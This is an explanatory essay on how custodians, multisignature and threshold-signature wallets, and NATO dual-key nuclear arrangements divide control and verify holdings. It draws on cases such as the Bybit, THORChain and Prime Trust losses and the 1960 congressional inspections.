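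An outsider can still check a private record directly with its keeper if the reporter gives permission in advance, as US futures brokers must for the bank accounts that hold their customers' money. An investment fund could similarly require its broker to let DTC confirm the broker's holdings to the fund's auditor. The auditor would see only the broker's total unless the fund's shares were in a separate account.

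## Keys split among several parties: multisignature and threshold signatures

A public blockchain carries out any transfer with a valid signature from the private key. It has no equivalent of DTC to decide whose instructions to accept.

Whoever holds a private key therefore has both custody of the coins and the power to authorize spending them, as FTX's managers did. A thief can also copy the key and leave the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing until the coins are gone. To separate the two duties again, several parties must share control, as two officers with separate keys do for some weapons.

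### Several keys or one divided key

Suppose a fund, its custodian and a trustee for the investors share a wallet, and any two of them can move the coins. In a multisignature wallet, or multisig, each has its own complete private key. The blockchain enforces the two-signature rule, often through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain.

A two-of-three threshold signature scheme divides one private key into three shares. Any two holders can use their shares to produce a single ordinary signature.

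Outsiders can usually see on the blockchain how many keys a multisig requires and which of them signed. A threshold signature looks just like one made with a single key. This keeps the fund's security arrangements private, but it also means an investor can't tell from the blockchain whether the key has been divided. Even a multisig doesn't show who holds each key, so the fund's manager could secretly hold all three.

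The protection depends on who holds the shares. If moving the coins takes k of n shares, a fund that holds k or more can move them alone. In a two-of-three wallet where the fund, the custodian and the trustee each hold one share, the fund needs one of the other two to move the coins. If the fund's own employees hold two shares, the wallet protects the fund against one dishonest employee but does little to protect the investors.

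### Shamir's secret sharing

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) introduced the standard way to divide a secret. The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no fewer, to be able to open a cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

Shamir's method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. For two-of-three control, a dealer encodes the secret in a line and gives each of the three holders a different point on it. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 11, for example, 13 becomes 2.

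Let the secret be 7, and let the dealer pick the random slope 3:

f(x) = 7 + 3x.

The shares are then

f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 → 2, f(3) = 16 → 5.

Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a number called a Lagrange weight, which depends only on which holders take part:

w₁ = 3 / (3 − 1) = 3/2, w₃ = 1 / (1 − 3) = −1/2.

Dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 → 1. The weights are therefore w₁ = 18 → 7 and w₃ = −6 → 5, and the secret is

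7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 → 7.

Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret from the share 10, because for each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that share. If the secret were 4, for example, the slope would be 6. Real keys use primes with more than 70 digits, and a threshold of k holders requires a polynomial of degree k − 1 instead of a line.

Shamir suggested that a company could use the method to sign checks. Any three executives would insert magnetic cards into a device, which would reassemble the key, sign the check and destroy the key. He pointed out that the device contained no secrets between uses and so needed no protection against inspection. But someone could modify the device to save a copy of the key the next time three executives used it, and could then sign checks without them.

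### How FROST signs without reassembling the key

A threshold signature avoids this weakness because the holders never reassemble the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one widely studied method.

FROST produces a Schnorr signature. With a single signer, this works as follows. G is a fixed public point on a curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The signer can therefore publish P = sG as a public key without revealing the private key s. To sign a message, the signer picks a new random number r and computes R = rG. A hash of R, P and the message gives a number c, called the challenge. The signer then computes

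z = r + cs.

The signature is R and z, and anyone can check that zG = R + cP.

Because the formula only adds r to a multiple of s, several holders can each compute a part of z and add the parts together. FROST does this in four steps:

1. **Key generation.** A trusted dealer can hand out Shamir shares, but then the dealer knows the whole key. Alternatively, each holder picks a random line and sends every other holder one point on it, and each holder adds up the points for its own position. For example, the lines 2 + x, 4 + 5x and 1 + 8x add up to 7 + 14x, which is 7 + 3x modulo 11. The holders get the shares 10, 2 and 5, and none of them ever knows the 7.
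2. **Round one.** Each participating holder i picks two random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, keeps them secret, and sends dᵢG and eᵢG to a coordinator.
3. **Round two.** The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of these points. From them, each holder computes the challenge c and a number ρᵢ that ties its contribution to this message and this group of signers. The holder then returns zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + c·wᵢ·sᵢ, where sᵢ is its key share and wᵢ its Lagrange weight.
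4. **Aggregation.** The coordinator adds the zᵢ to get z, and should check the signature before publishing it.

Take holders 1 and 3 again, with a challenge of 4. Suppose their random parts, dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ, come to 2 and 8. Then

z₁ = 2 + 4 × 7 × 10 = 282 → 7,

z₃ = 8 + 4 × 5 × 5 = 108 → 9,

z = 7 + 9 = 16 → 5.

A single signer with the whole key and the random number 2 + 8 = 10 would get the same answer, 10 + 4 × 7 = 38 → 5. The coordinator saw only the signature shares, 7 and 9, in which the random numbers hid the key shares. The holders must delete their random numbers afterwards, because anyone who sees enough signature shares made with the same random numbers can calculate a key share.

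FROST produces a signature on any message the coordinator sends unless the holders refuse, and Connolly and colleagues leave each application to check whether a message is acceptable. A holder can also prevent a valid signature by sending a wrong number or none. The coordinator can identify who sent a wrong number and try again with other holders, if there are enough.

### Refreshing the shares

A thief might steal one share this year and another next year. Shamir noted that the dealer can prevent this by choosing a new polynomial with the same secret. If the line changes from 7 + 3x to 7 + 8x, the shares become 4, 1 and 9. A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one would calculate

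7 × 10 + 5 × 9 = 115 → 5,

which is wrong. The public key stays the same, so nobody has to move the coins.

Refreshing helps only if the holders destroy the old shares, since any two of those still reveal the secret. It also can't help once a thief has enough shares from one period to reconstruct the key. The holders then have to create a new key and move the coins before the thief does.

### Standards in 2026

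FROST has a detailed public specification, but Connolly and colleagues state that it "is not a standard". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards many governments and companies follow, is still collecting proposals for threshold methods. It published its final invitation, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), in January. According to *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026), 23 teams submitted 26 outlines in the first round. NIST scheduled 24 talks for a third round in September and October, and full submissions come later.

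Some proposals are for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break Schnorr signatures. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* lists a threshold version of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature that NIST has standardized for single signers. For now, a custodian that wants threshold signatures has to evaluate the method and the software largely by itself or hire someone who can.

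### How much protection several holders give

Let q be the probability that a thief compromises any one holder in a given year, by hacking, bribery or deception. If the holders are independent, the probability that the thief compromises at least two of three is

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

With q = 0.05 this is 0.00725, or about 1 in 138. For three of five it is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 1 in 860. A single key would have a risk of 1 in 20.

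If there is also a 0.01 probability of a common cause, meaning an event that compromises all the holders at once, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99P, where P is the risk without it. This gives about 0.017 for two of three and 0.011 for three of five. Moving from three holders to five now cuts the risk by only about 35 percent, down from 84 percent without the common cause, and no number of extra holders can bring it below 1 percent. At that point the fund would gain more by making the holders less alike.

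Several keys can be compromised at once if the holders' devices come from the same supplier. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* describes thefts from more than 300 devices that seem to have come from one reseller. Researchers who opened some of them found an extra chip and antenna that captured the owners' recovery phrases, from which a thief can recreate their keys. If a fund had bought all three holders' devices from that reseller, a thief might have obtained all three keys. Holders can also compromise several keys at once by colluding.

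### Lost shares and frozen coins

Raising the threshold makes theft harder but permanent loss of the coins more likely. If two shares of a two-of-three wallet are lost, nobody can spend the coins with the remaining one. The table assumes that each share has a 5 percent chance of being stolen and a 5 percent chance of being lost, and that all these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Chance of theft | Chance of freezing |
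|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.116% | 0.116% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring all five almost eliminates theft in this calculation, but the coins freeze more than one time in five. Going from two of three to two of five roughly triples the risk of theft, because the thief has more holders to choose from and still needs only two. Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1, as in two of three or three of five, which tolerates the loss of k − 1 shares and the theft of another k − 1.

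A holder who refuses to sign has the same effect as a lost share, so a minority can have a veto. Investors may use such a scheme for exactly this reason, but Shamir warned that vetoes could paralyze a group.

A dishonest participant could freeze the coins during key generation. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes a flaw in several programs that let one participant secretly raise the threshold. In the example above, a holder could contribute a curve with an x³ term instead of a line. The combined curve would then take four points to determine, but there are only three holders. The others can prevent this by checking that each contribution has the right number of terms.

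### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The coins, including 401,347 ether, were in a multisignature wallet that required at least three signers, and the thieves didn't steal any of the signers' keys.

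Bybit used a web service called Safe to prepare transactions and collect signatures. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that on 4 February a Safe developer downloaded a malicious project, probably after someone tricked him into it. The attackers took over his laptop and used his login sessions to get past the service's other security checks. They then added code to Safe's website that behaved normally for every customer except Bybit.

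Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the code did when a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine transfer:

1. It saved a copy of the real transaction.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's device for signature.
3. After the signer approved, it put the real transaction's details back beside the new signature, so the next signer would also see a routine transfer.

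Bybit's wallet was a short program that looked up its rules in another program. The substituted transaction replaced that other program's address with the address of one belonging to the attackers, and sent no coins itself. Once the transaction had all three signatures, the attackers submitted it themselves and could then empty the wallet without asking anyone to sign again.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last signer. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said he had checked the web address and the details on the page, but not the data on his hardware device before signing. Putting all the blame on him would be unfair. Rivas and colleagues show that some devices would have displayed long codes that few people could interpret. The clearest warning was an operation type of 1 instead of 0, but Bybit had legitimately approved a transaction of that type on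 14 January.

On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. Investigations by two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, pointed to Safe instead, though Sygnia found no flaw in Safe's smart contracts, according to DL News. Bybit said neither firm had found signs of a break-in to Bybit's systems. Bybit had hired both firms, but Safe also confirmed that the attackers had compromised Safe's systems.

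Safe's website was a common cause in the earlier calculation, because three people had separate keys but all relied on the same page to see what they were signing.

### Thefts in 2026

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. Its administrative wallet had five signers, and attackers misled two of them into signing transactions in advance, according to BlockSec (2026). Signatures on Solana normally expire quickly, but the attackers used a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody submits it. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes the deception to North Korean actors. Like Bybit's signers, the two kept their keys but didn't understand what they had approved.

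In two other thefts, attackers broke the threshold method itself or compromised the computers running it. THORChain, a network for exchanging coins between blockchains, lost about $10 million on 15 May. Its validators, the computers that jointly run the network, held shares of each vault's key and signed with an older method called GG20. The attacker joined as a validator and supplied a defective number during key generation. He deliberately failed 864 signing attempts over two and a half days, and each failure leaked a little of the other validators' shares until he had the whole key.

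The formula for independent holders assumes that a corrupt holder can reveal only its own share. At THORChain, one corrupt holder was enough to defeat that vault's threshold. The attacker combined three flaws that the original software's developers had fixed separately in 2023 and 2024, but THORChain was using an older version. FROST doesn't use the type of encryption that the attacker exploited, though other software can have other flaws. THORChain is considering whether to require two keys that use different cryptography, so that a single flaw can't expose both.

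Chainflip, a similar network, lost about $12.6 million on 21 November. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker apparently exploited a flaw in a networking library that all its validators used, and copied key shares from their machines. The company has not confirmed every step. If its account is right, this was a common-cause failure, and adding validators that ran the same software might not have helped.

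An automatic monitor detected the first Chainflip theft within eight minutes, but staff were still testing it and it didn't alert anyone directly. Twenty-two minutes after the warning, the attacker emptied a second vault, which included about $4 million in stablecoins. Chainflip later switched to new keys, but about three hours after that the attacker took another 10.48 bitcoin that were still under the old key, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*.

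### What holders must check for themselves

A holder's signature is worth little unless the holder knows what the transaction does. For an ordinary payment, the holder needs to check the amount and destination. The Bybit and Drift cases show that holders also need to look for changes to the wallet's rules or administrators, which can be more dangerous than a large payment. They should also know when an unused signature expires.

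Each holder should read the transaction on a device that doesn't depend on the website that prepared it, preferably with software from a different supplier. If the device shows only codes, the holder can decode the transaction on a separate computer or refuse to sign. Rivas and colleagues also recommend a simpler wallet program that permits only the transfers a company needs. Bybit's wallet could run any outside program that three signers approved, so if they approved the wrong one by mistake, the company could lose everything in the wallet.

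Holders also have to confirm that each request came from someone entitled to make it. A telephone call helps only if the holder finds the number independently, because whoever sent a false request could also supply a false number. The NFA's letters to Peregrine's post office box failed for the same reason. These checks take time, and people who approve dozens of routine transfers a day may stop reading each one. A fund could reserve the full procedure for large payments and rule changes, and use software to reject anything outside preset limits.

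An outside custodian faces a harder task when the fund may be dishonest. The fund can send a readable request to pay a supplier that its manager owns. To catch this, the custodian needs the supplier's contract, evidence of delivery, or a list of payments that the investors have approved. A custodian that signs whenever the fund's paperwork looks complete protects investors against hackers but does little to protect them against the fund.

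## Dual-key control of NATO nuclear weapons

Since the late 1950s, the United States and some of its NATO allies have shared control of nuclear weapons in Europe. American personnel keep the warhead, while the host country owns the missile or aircraft that would carry it and provides the crew. Both governments must agree to use the weapon.

NATO's leaders adopted the plan in December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified report by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes how the work was divided. The United States would supply the custodians and control the release of the warheads. The ally would provide the storage site and defend it against enemy troops and saboteurs.

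### Custody, possession, authority and physical ability

Suppose an allied pilot is sitting in his own air force's jet with an American bomb under the wing, and one armed American sergeant is standing beside the jet.

The bomb is in American custody, which NATO's military headquarters defined as enough control that it would take "an act of force" to get the weapon without authorization. The definition did not specify how much force, but the pilot would have to defy the sergeant.

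The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, but it never used the word "custody". The Secretary of State introduced that word in 1957, and critics in Congress objected that the Pentagon was using it in place of the stricter term, "possession".

The pilot must wait until both governments have exercised their authority to order the weapon's use. The sergeant is the only physical obstacle to his using it without those orders.

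How much physical ability an ally had depended on the weapon. Around 1960, before coded locks, the arrangements were as follows:

| Weapon | What the ally's crew had | What the Americans kept |
|---|---|---|
| Honest John, a short-range rocket | The rocket and launcher | A part without which the warhead could not explode |
| Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile | The missile on its launcher, with the warhead fitted | The arming plug, the motor igniters and control of the firing console |
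| Thor and Jupiter, longer-range missiles | The missile, with the warhead fitted | One of two launch keys |
| Aircraft on alert | The aircraft, with the bomb attached | A guard |

The Pentagon thought that removing a part from Thor or Jupiter missiles would delay a launch too much. American custody of the missiles therefore depended on one key, a "thin thread" in the words of the Pentagon history.

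### Thor missiles in Britain

Britain and the United States signed the Thor agreement on 22 February 1958. According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), Britain received 60 missiles with a range of 1,500 miles, each about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Royal Air Force (RAF) operated them, and American officers had custody of the warheads. Under pressure from the opposition at home, the British government had asked for a clause on later missiles that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

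A launch took 15 minutes. The crew checked the equipment, raised the missile and fueled it. In the last phase the officers received authenticated codes and turned their keys. The British key controlled the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. Each officer's orders came through his own country's chain of command, so a false order in one chain would not have reached both officers. Bybit's signers lacked this protection because they all relied on one website.

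The original plan was to store the warheads separately from the missiles, which would have given the Americans much firmer control. But preparing a Thor missile would then have taken 57 hours if the warheads were in a central store, or 24 hours if they were at the main bases. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. A Thor with its warhead fitted could be ready in 15 minutes, and in May 1960 officials decided to fit the warheads. The US Secretary of State had been warned that if holding one key gave the United States exclusive custody, Britain could legally claim exclusive custody too, because it held the other key.

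The keys were also less secure than they looked. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system. The American veto was weaker than the British one, even though the United States owned the warheads. Twigge and Scott think it possible that British crews could have armed their missiles alone in a crisis, but virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal, because only one American took part in each launch.

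The RAF took the last Thors out of service in August 1963.

### Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey

Italy received 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15, under the command of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general. Most allies on the continent had declined such missiles, many because they feared provoking the Soviet Union or angering their own voters. Under arrangements with Turkey completed in October 1959, which Bernstein calls "cumbersome" in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Turkey would own the missiles and the United States would own the warheads.

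During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and his senior officials worried that somebody might fire a Jupiter missile in Turkey without authorization. They evidently did not trust the American key to prevent this. The United States removed the Jupiters from Italy and Turkey in April 1963, under a secret deal with the Soviet Union that helped end the crisis, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

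### The inspection of 1960

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supervised the American nuclear program for Congress. In 1958 the Defense Department assured the committee that custodians would keep the nuclear parts of weapons separate from aircraft and missiles. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander, Lauris Norstad, decided to put allied aircraft on alert with complete weapons attached. The committee complained that it heard about this only after the procedures had taken effect.

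In late 1960 a subcommittee under Congressman Chet Holifield visited 15 nuclear weapon sites in eight countries. A State Department official who set out to visit typical sites got only as far as Paris because Norstad objected.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a February 1961 briefing at which officials discussed the state of custody. At one base, a fence surrounded two armed jets. Four guards stood outside it, and a single American serviceman stood inside with custody of both bombs. An American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said the jets could clearly take off with the bombs if the ally wanted them to. Another official said a congressman had found the American key to one weapon hanging on a control room wall.

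At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the arrangement was "just a token custody on our part". He worried about a "Colonel's Revolt", in which rebel officers might seize the weapons. One base had relied on commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

Officials and legislators had already spent much of 1960 arguing about the law. Senator Clinton Anderson, then the committee's chairman, believed that loading an American bomb onto an ally's aircraft created joint custody, which required a new law. Holifield thought a guard beside a parked aircraft was nearly as good as one outside a bunker, but that custody ended at takeoff. The Defense Department maintained that a custodian who could prevent a launch had full possession of the weapon.

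Holifield's distinction came closest to testing physical ability, but it assumed that the guard could stop the aircraft from leaving. What officials learned about the single serviceman made that doubtful.

The inspectors were not neutral. According to a State Department appraisal, they "found what many of them hoped to find". But Wiesner, who worked for the president rather than the committee, also concluded that the American military had been operating illegally.

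### Permissive action links

The inspectors recommended a coded lock, called a permissive action link, for every weapon in NATO Europe. The lock is part of the weapon or attached to it, and prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. Early versions were fairly simple, but some later ones also disable the weapon if somebody tampers with it.

Harold Agnew, a consultant to the committee, had proposed an electronic device with a master control held by Americans. In April 1962 Kennedy ordered an urgent effort to develop and install such locks on weapons abroad. *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (Executive Office of the President, June 1962) outlines a crash program for Europe. The administration asked Congress for an extra $23.3 million.

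With the locks in place, an ally that overpowered the guard would have had a bomb it could not readily detonate, rather than one ready to use. NATO's definition of custody did not capture this improvement, since an act of force was enough to take the weapon with or without the locks.

Lemnitzer accepted the locks for some uses but told Holifield that a device introduced too quickly could leave American forces "disarmed, in effect." If a nuclear attack destroyed a headquarters or cut communications, troops might have weapons and no way to get the code. The committee shared this concern about weapons on American ships, where no ally could seize them. A fund that requires too many key holders takes a similar risk.

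The locks also strengthened only the American side's control. At the February 1961 briefing, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter suggested giving host countries a code of their own, so that each weapon would need two codes. Others at the meeting said it would be perfectly feasible to require signals from the United States, the host and NATO's commander. With Agnew's master control, only the Americans could withhold the code, and an ally's veto still depended on its crews and aircraft.

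### American bombs in Europe in 2026

The missiles are gone, but the United States still shares nuclear bombs with its allies. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host the bombs, currently the B61-12 version, in underground vaults beneath aircraft shelters. Allied crews practice with dummy bombs in an annual exercise. A real mission would need approval from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, the American president and the British prime minister.

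Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35A jets and join NATO's nuclear mission. In June 2026, Європейська правда's *ЗМІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, relayed claims that Britain might drop the purchase. Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* (2026) reported in July that Britain was still studying the size of the fleet and its refueling needs. By late August the purchase was going ahead again, with at least 12 jets, according to El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026). In November, the Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026) said the jets were still expected to go to RAF Marham.

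If that happens, Britain will return to something like the Thor arrangement, with British crews and American warheads. Bowen argues for a second nuclear system under sovereign British control in *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'* (2026).

At RAF Lakenheath, another British base, the jets by contrast belong to the US Air Force. The Federation of American Scientists identified work on a security fence around 22 shelters with vaults for B61-12 bombs, though it is unclear whether any bombs have arrived. Britain would own neither the bombs nor the aircraft, so it could object to a mission but would have no crew of its own to withhold.

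The same issue arose in 1983, when the United States was preparing to station cruise missiles in Britain. Lord Kennet asked what it would cost to have a British "finger on the safety catch". The government replied that Britain had owned and manned the Thor missiles and paid nearly all the costs (Hansard, 1983). It then estimated what it would cost Britain to provide 160 cruise missiles itself. The government evidently thought that a physical veto came with owning the missiles, which would be expensive.

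### What the second key could and could not do

Dual control lets either keyholder block an action, but it does not help them verify a report. An RAF officer could refuse to turn his key, but holding it did not let him find out how many warheads the Americans had in Britain or whether they worked.

When two countries staff the same site, each can learn what the other is doing there. During the Cuban crisis the head of RAF Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, made 59 of the 60 Thor missiles ready, apparently without consulting the Americans. He knew that the American custodians' headquarters in Britain would notice and tell its superiors. But Twigge and Scott note that the political scientist Scott Sagan found no sign in the available records that senior officials in Washington knew of the British alert, so the information American officers had may not have reached the people who needed it.

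Congress had a similar problem before 1960. It relied on the Pentagon's statements about custody, which could not be verified by the presence of keys and guards. Inspectors checked the statements by visiting the sites and found that some custodians, like Madoff's nominal custodians, could not do what their title implied.

Dual control can reliably block an action only if each party can physically stop it. In 1960, an allied government could have kept its crews on the ground by refusing to take part, but the jets might have left even if the American serviceman inside the fence had refused. The coded locks corrected that weakness without requiring more guards.

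### Reassurance and legal fiction

Supporters of nuclear sharing thought it reassured allies who doubted the United States would risk its own cities to defend them. Norstad opposed removing the Jupiters if that would destroy the program's "useful psychological effect", according to a 1963 Joint Chiefs paper published by the Wilson Center. An ally that has a part in using American weapons also has less reason to build its own, and West Germany, Italy and Turkey never did.

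The evidence that nuclear sharing limited proliferation is only suggestive. France tested its own bomb in 1960, and by 1962 French troops also had equipment that could deliver American warheads. Treaties, cost and American pressure may have restrained other allies. When Congress loosened the rules on sharing nuclear information and materials in 1958, some scientists feared that the change might help a fourth country acquire nuclear weapons.

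Allies may also have cared more about the American commitment than about their own veto. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* reports that the West German and Italian governments did not ask when or how the United States might use the weapons stationed on their soil.

Holifield's committee called the custody system "fictional", which was fair for the armed jets in 1960 but much less so for the Honest John rockets, because Americans kept an essential part of them. To reassure allies, who wanted weapons they could use within minutes, the military attached bombs to the allies' aircraft, which left American custody very weak. Coded locks eased this conflict between readiness and custody because a bomb could stay on an ally's aircraft without the ally being able to use it.

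Even with the locks, the custodians still depend on the host country. In 2019 a dispute over Syria raised doubts about the safety of some 50 American bombs at Incirlik Air Base in Turkey, a concern dating almost to the first deployments there in 1959, according to the National Security Archive (2019). If Turkish forces seized the bombs, the locks would make them hard to use, but the United States would still have to get them back.

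## What a custodian's record proves and what it leaves out

The American serviceman who guarded two armed jets in 1960 could confirm that both bombs were there, but he could not vouch for any other base. Similarly, a financial custodian knows about the client's account but little else about the client's business.

Suppose a company wants a loan and tells the lender that it owns 10,000 shares worth $500,000. It adds that it has not pledged the shares, that its report lists all its accounts, that it owes only $50,000, and that last month's payments went to suppliers. An independent bank holds the shares and the company's cash, so the lender can ask the bank about each claim.

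| Claim | What the bank can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | It holds the shares | Whether assets held elsewhere exist |
| Quantity | The number on a given date | The number on dates nobody asks about |
| Ownership | Whose name is on the account | Whether the client holds the shares for somebody else |
| Freedom from pledge | Pledges that the bank has agreed to or received notice of | Pledges that only the client and another lender know about |
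| Value | The market price, if the shares trade | The value of a stake that nobody trades |
| Completeness | Every account the client has at this bank | Accounts at other banks |
| Liabilities | What the client owes the bank | What it owes everyone else |
| Purpose of payments | The amount, the date and the receiving account | Whether the client got anything in return |

The bank's evidence is strong for the first two claims and gets weaker for the later ones. If the shares are in a private company, for example, the client may value them at $50 each when a buyer would pay $20. The bank's record would show 10,000 shares in either case.

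A custodian's record may not show that shares have been pledged as security for a loan. The custodian knows about the pledge if it has agreed to follow the lender's instructions. But in the United States the lender can instead file a notice with a state office, as JPMorgan did for its loan to General Motors, and the custodian may never hear of it. A careful lender therefore searches the state register as well as the custodian's record.

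A client's shares are also not safe if the custodian's creditors can claim them. US law deals with this in Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted. SIFMA's *Motion of Amici Curiae for Leave to File a Brief* (2026), which the securities industry association filed with two other trade groups, explains that a custodian and its client can agree to treat almost any property, including cash and crypto, as a "financial asset". The custodian then holds the property for its clients, and the custodian's creditors cannot take what is needed to meet the clients' claims.

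### Two firms with the same record

Let s be the complete state of an organization, including its assets, debts and contracts, and let h(s) be the part that the custodian observes. If two organizations are in different states s₁ and s₂ but

h(s₁) = h(s₂),

then their custodians' records are identical, and any test T that uses only the record gives both the same result:

T(h(s₁)) = T(h(s₂)).

A cleverer analyst cannot get around this. Telling the two apart takes a second source that covers something in which they differ.

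Take two firms that each have 100 in the bank and report no debts. Firm A's report is true, while firm B has an undisclosed debt of 80. Their net assets are

A: 100 − 0 = 100, B: 100 − 80 = 20.

The bank truthfully confirms 100 for both. Proof of reserves has the same gap.

A full list of transactions would widen h(s) and might help. If B borrowed the 80 last year at 6 percent interest, the list may show 80 coming in and then 0.4 going out every month. But B could describe the 80 as a customer's payment, and if all the interest is due at the end of the loan, the list would show no monthly payments. B's creditor could confirm the loan in a letter, but the new lender would have to know who the creditor is.

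Now take a firm that has 50 and reports 100. It borrows 50 for the day of the count, the bank confirms 100, and the firm repays the loan the next morning. At 10 percent a year, one day's interest is

50 × 0.10 / 365 ≈ 0.014.

The firm would have to keep the loan all year, and pay 5, to be safe against a count on any day. This is why the US custody rule lets the accountant choose the date of the surprise examination. It is even better for the accountant to ask the bank for the balance on a random past day, because the firm can no longer change that balance.

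On the day of the count the firm also owes 50, so its net assets are 100 − 50 = 50, the same as the day before. Someone who could see the firm's debts would not be misled by that day's balance, but someone who can see only the balance has to check it on more dates.

### Valid instructions and harmful payments

A fund manager tells the custodian to pay $300,000 to a research company. He has the authority to approve the payment, his signature is genuine and the account has enough money. But the company belongs to his sister and has done no research. The custodian makes the payment and records it correctly, and the fund's ledger matches that record, yet the investors have lost $300,000. This is authorized misuse, a harmful payment ordered by someone with the authority to make it.

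Custodians have reasons to carry out such orders. The fund's contract normally requires them to follow valid instructions, and a custodian that delays a genuine payment may have to compensate the fund. Custodians also often know little about what a payment is for. James Brennan, a forensic accountant, examined the accounts of Prime Trust, a bankrupt crypto custodian. According to *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, 2025), he found that the bank statements showed money moving between Prime's accounts but lacked enough detail to identify its source, intended recipient or purpose.

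Victims sometimes argue that the bank knew more than it admits. The trustee of Kossoff, a bankrupt law firm, has sued JPMorgan Chase, alleging that it helped the firm's principal steal at least $18.5 million from clients, according to Law360's *JPMorgan Aided Ex-Atty Kossoff's $18.5M Theft, Trustee Says*. A lawyer who controls his firm's accounts can give a bank valid orders to pay out clients' money, so a case like this may well depend on what the bank's staff noticed.

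Funds can limit authorized misuse by restricting where money may go. *Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2009) describes hedge funds whose brokers may send money only to the fund's own bank account. The investigators whose reports the paper studies considered a fund's controls to be of "institutional quality" only if every transfer needed one signature from inside the fund and one from an independent third party. Either control would make the payment to the sister harder, though the first fails if the manager can add the sister's company to the list of approved recipients.

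### Prime Trust's lost wallet

We have assumed so far that the custodian is honest, competent and solvent. Prime Trust, a Nevada-chartered trust company, served about 140 crypto businesses and thousands of their users. At its peak it held more than $3.8 billion in cash and crypto.

In March 2018 Prime created several offline wallets, including one whose address ended in 98f. Anyone approving a transfer from it needed a physical signing device. Prime had etched the backup recovery phrases into steel. 404 Media's *'The Wallet Event'*, quoting the interim chief executive's bankruptcy declaration, reports that Prime lost the steel as well.

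Prime didn't notice for a long time that it couldn't open its old wallet. It began moving its crypto to a new platform in July 2019, and in early 2020 it believed the move was complete. In January 2021 it mistakenly gave customers deposit addresses for the old wallet, and some of them sent coins there. Staff discovered the problem in December 2021, when a customer asked to withdraw more ether than Prime had on the new platform and they went looking for the rest.

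The public blockchain showed exactly how many coins were in the 98f wallet. If Prime had compared its ledger with the blockchain, these deposits would have matched. The comparison would have shown that the coins were there, but not that Prime could give them back. A small test transfer in January 2021 would have revealed the problem before customers deposited anything.

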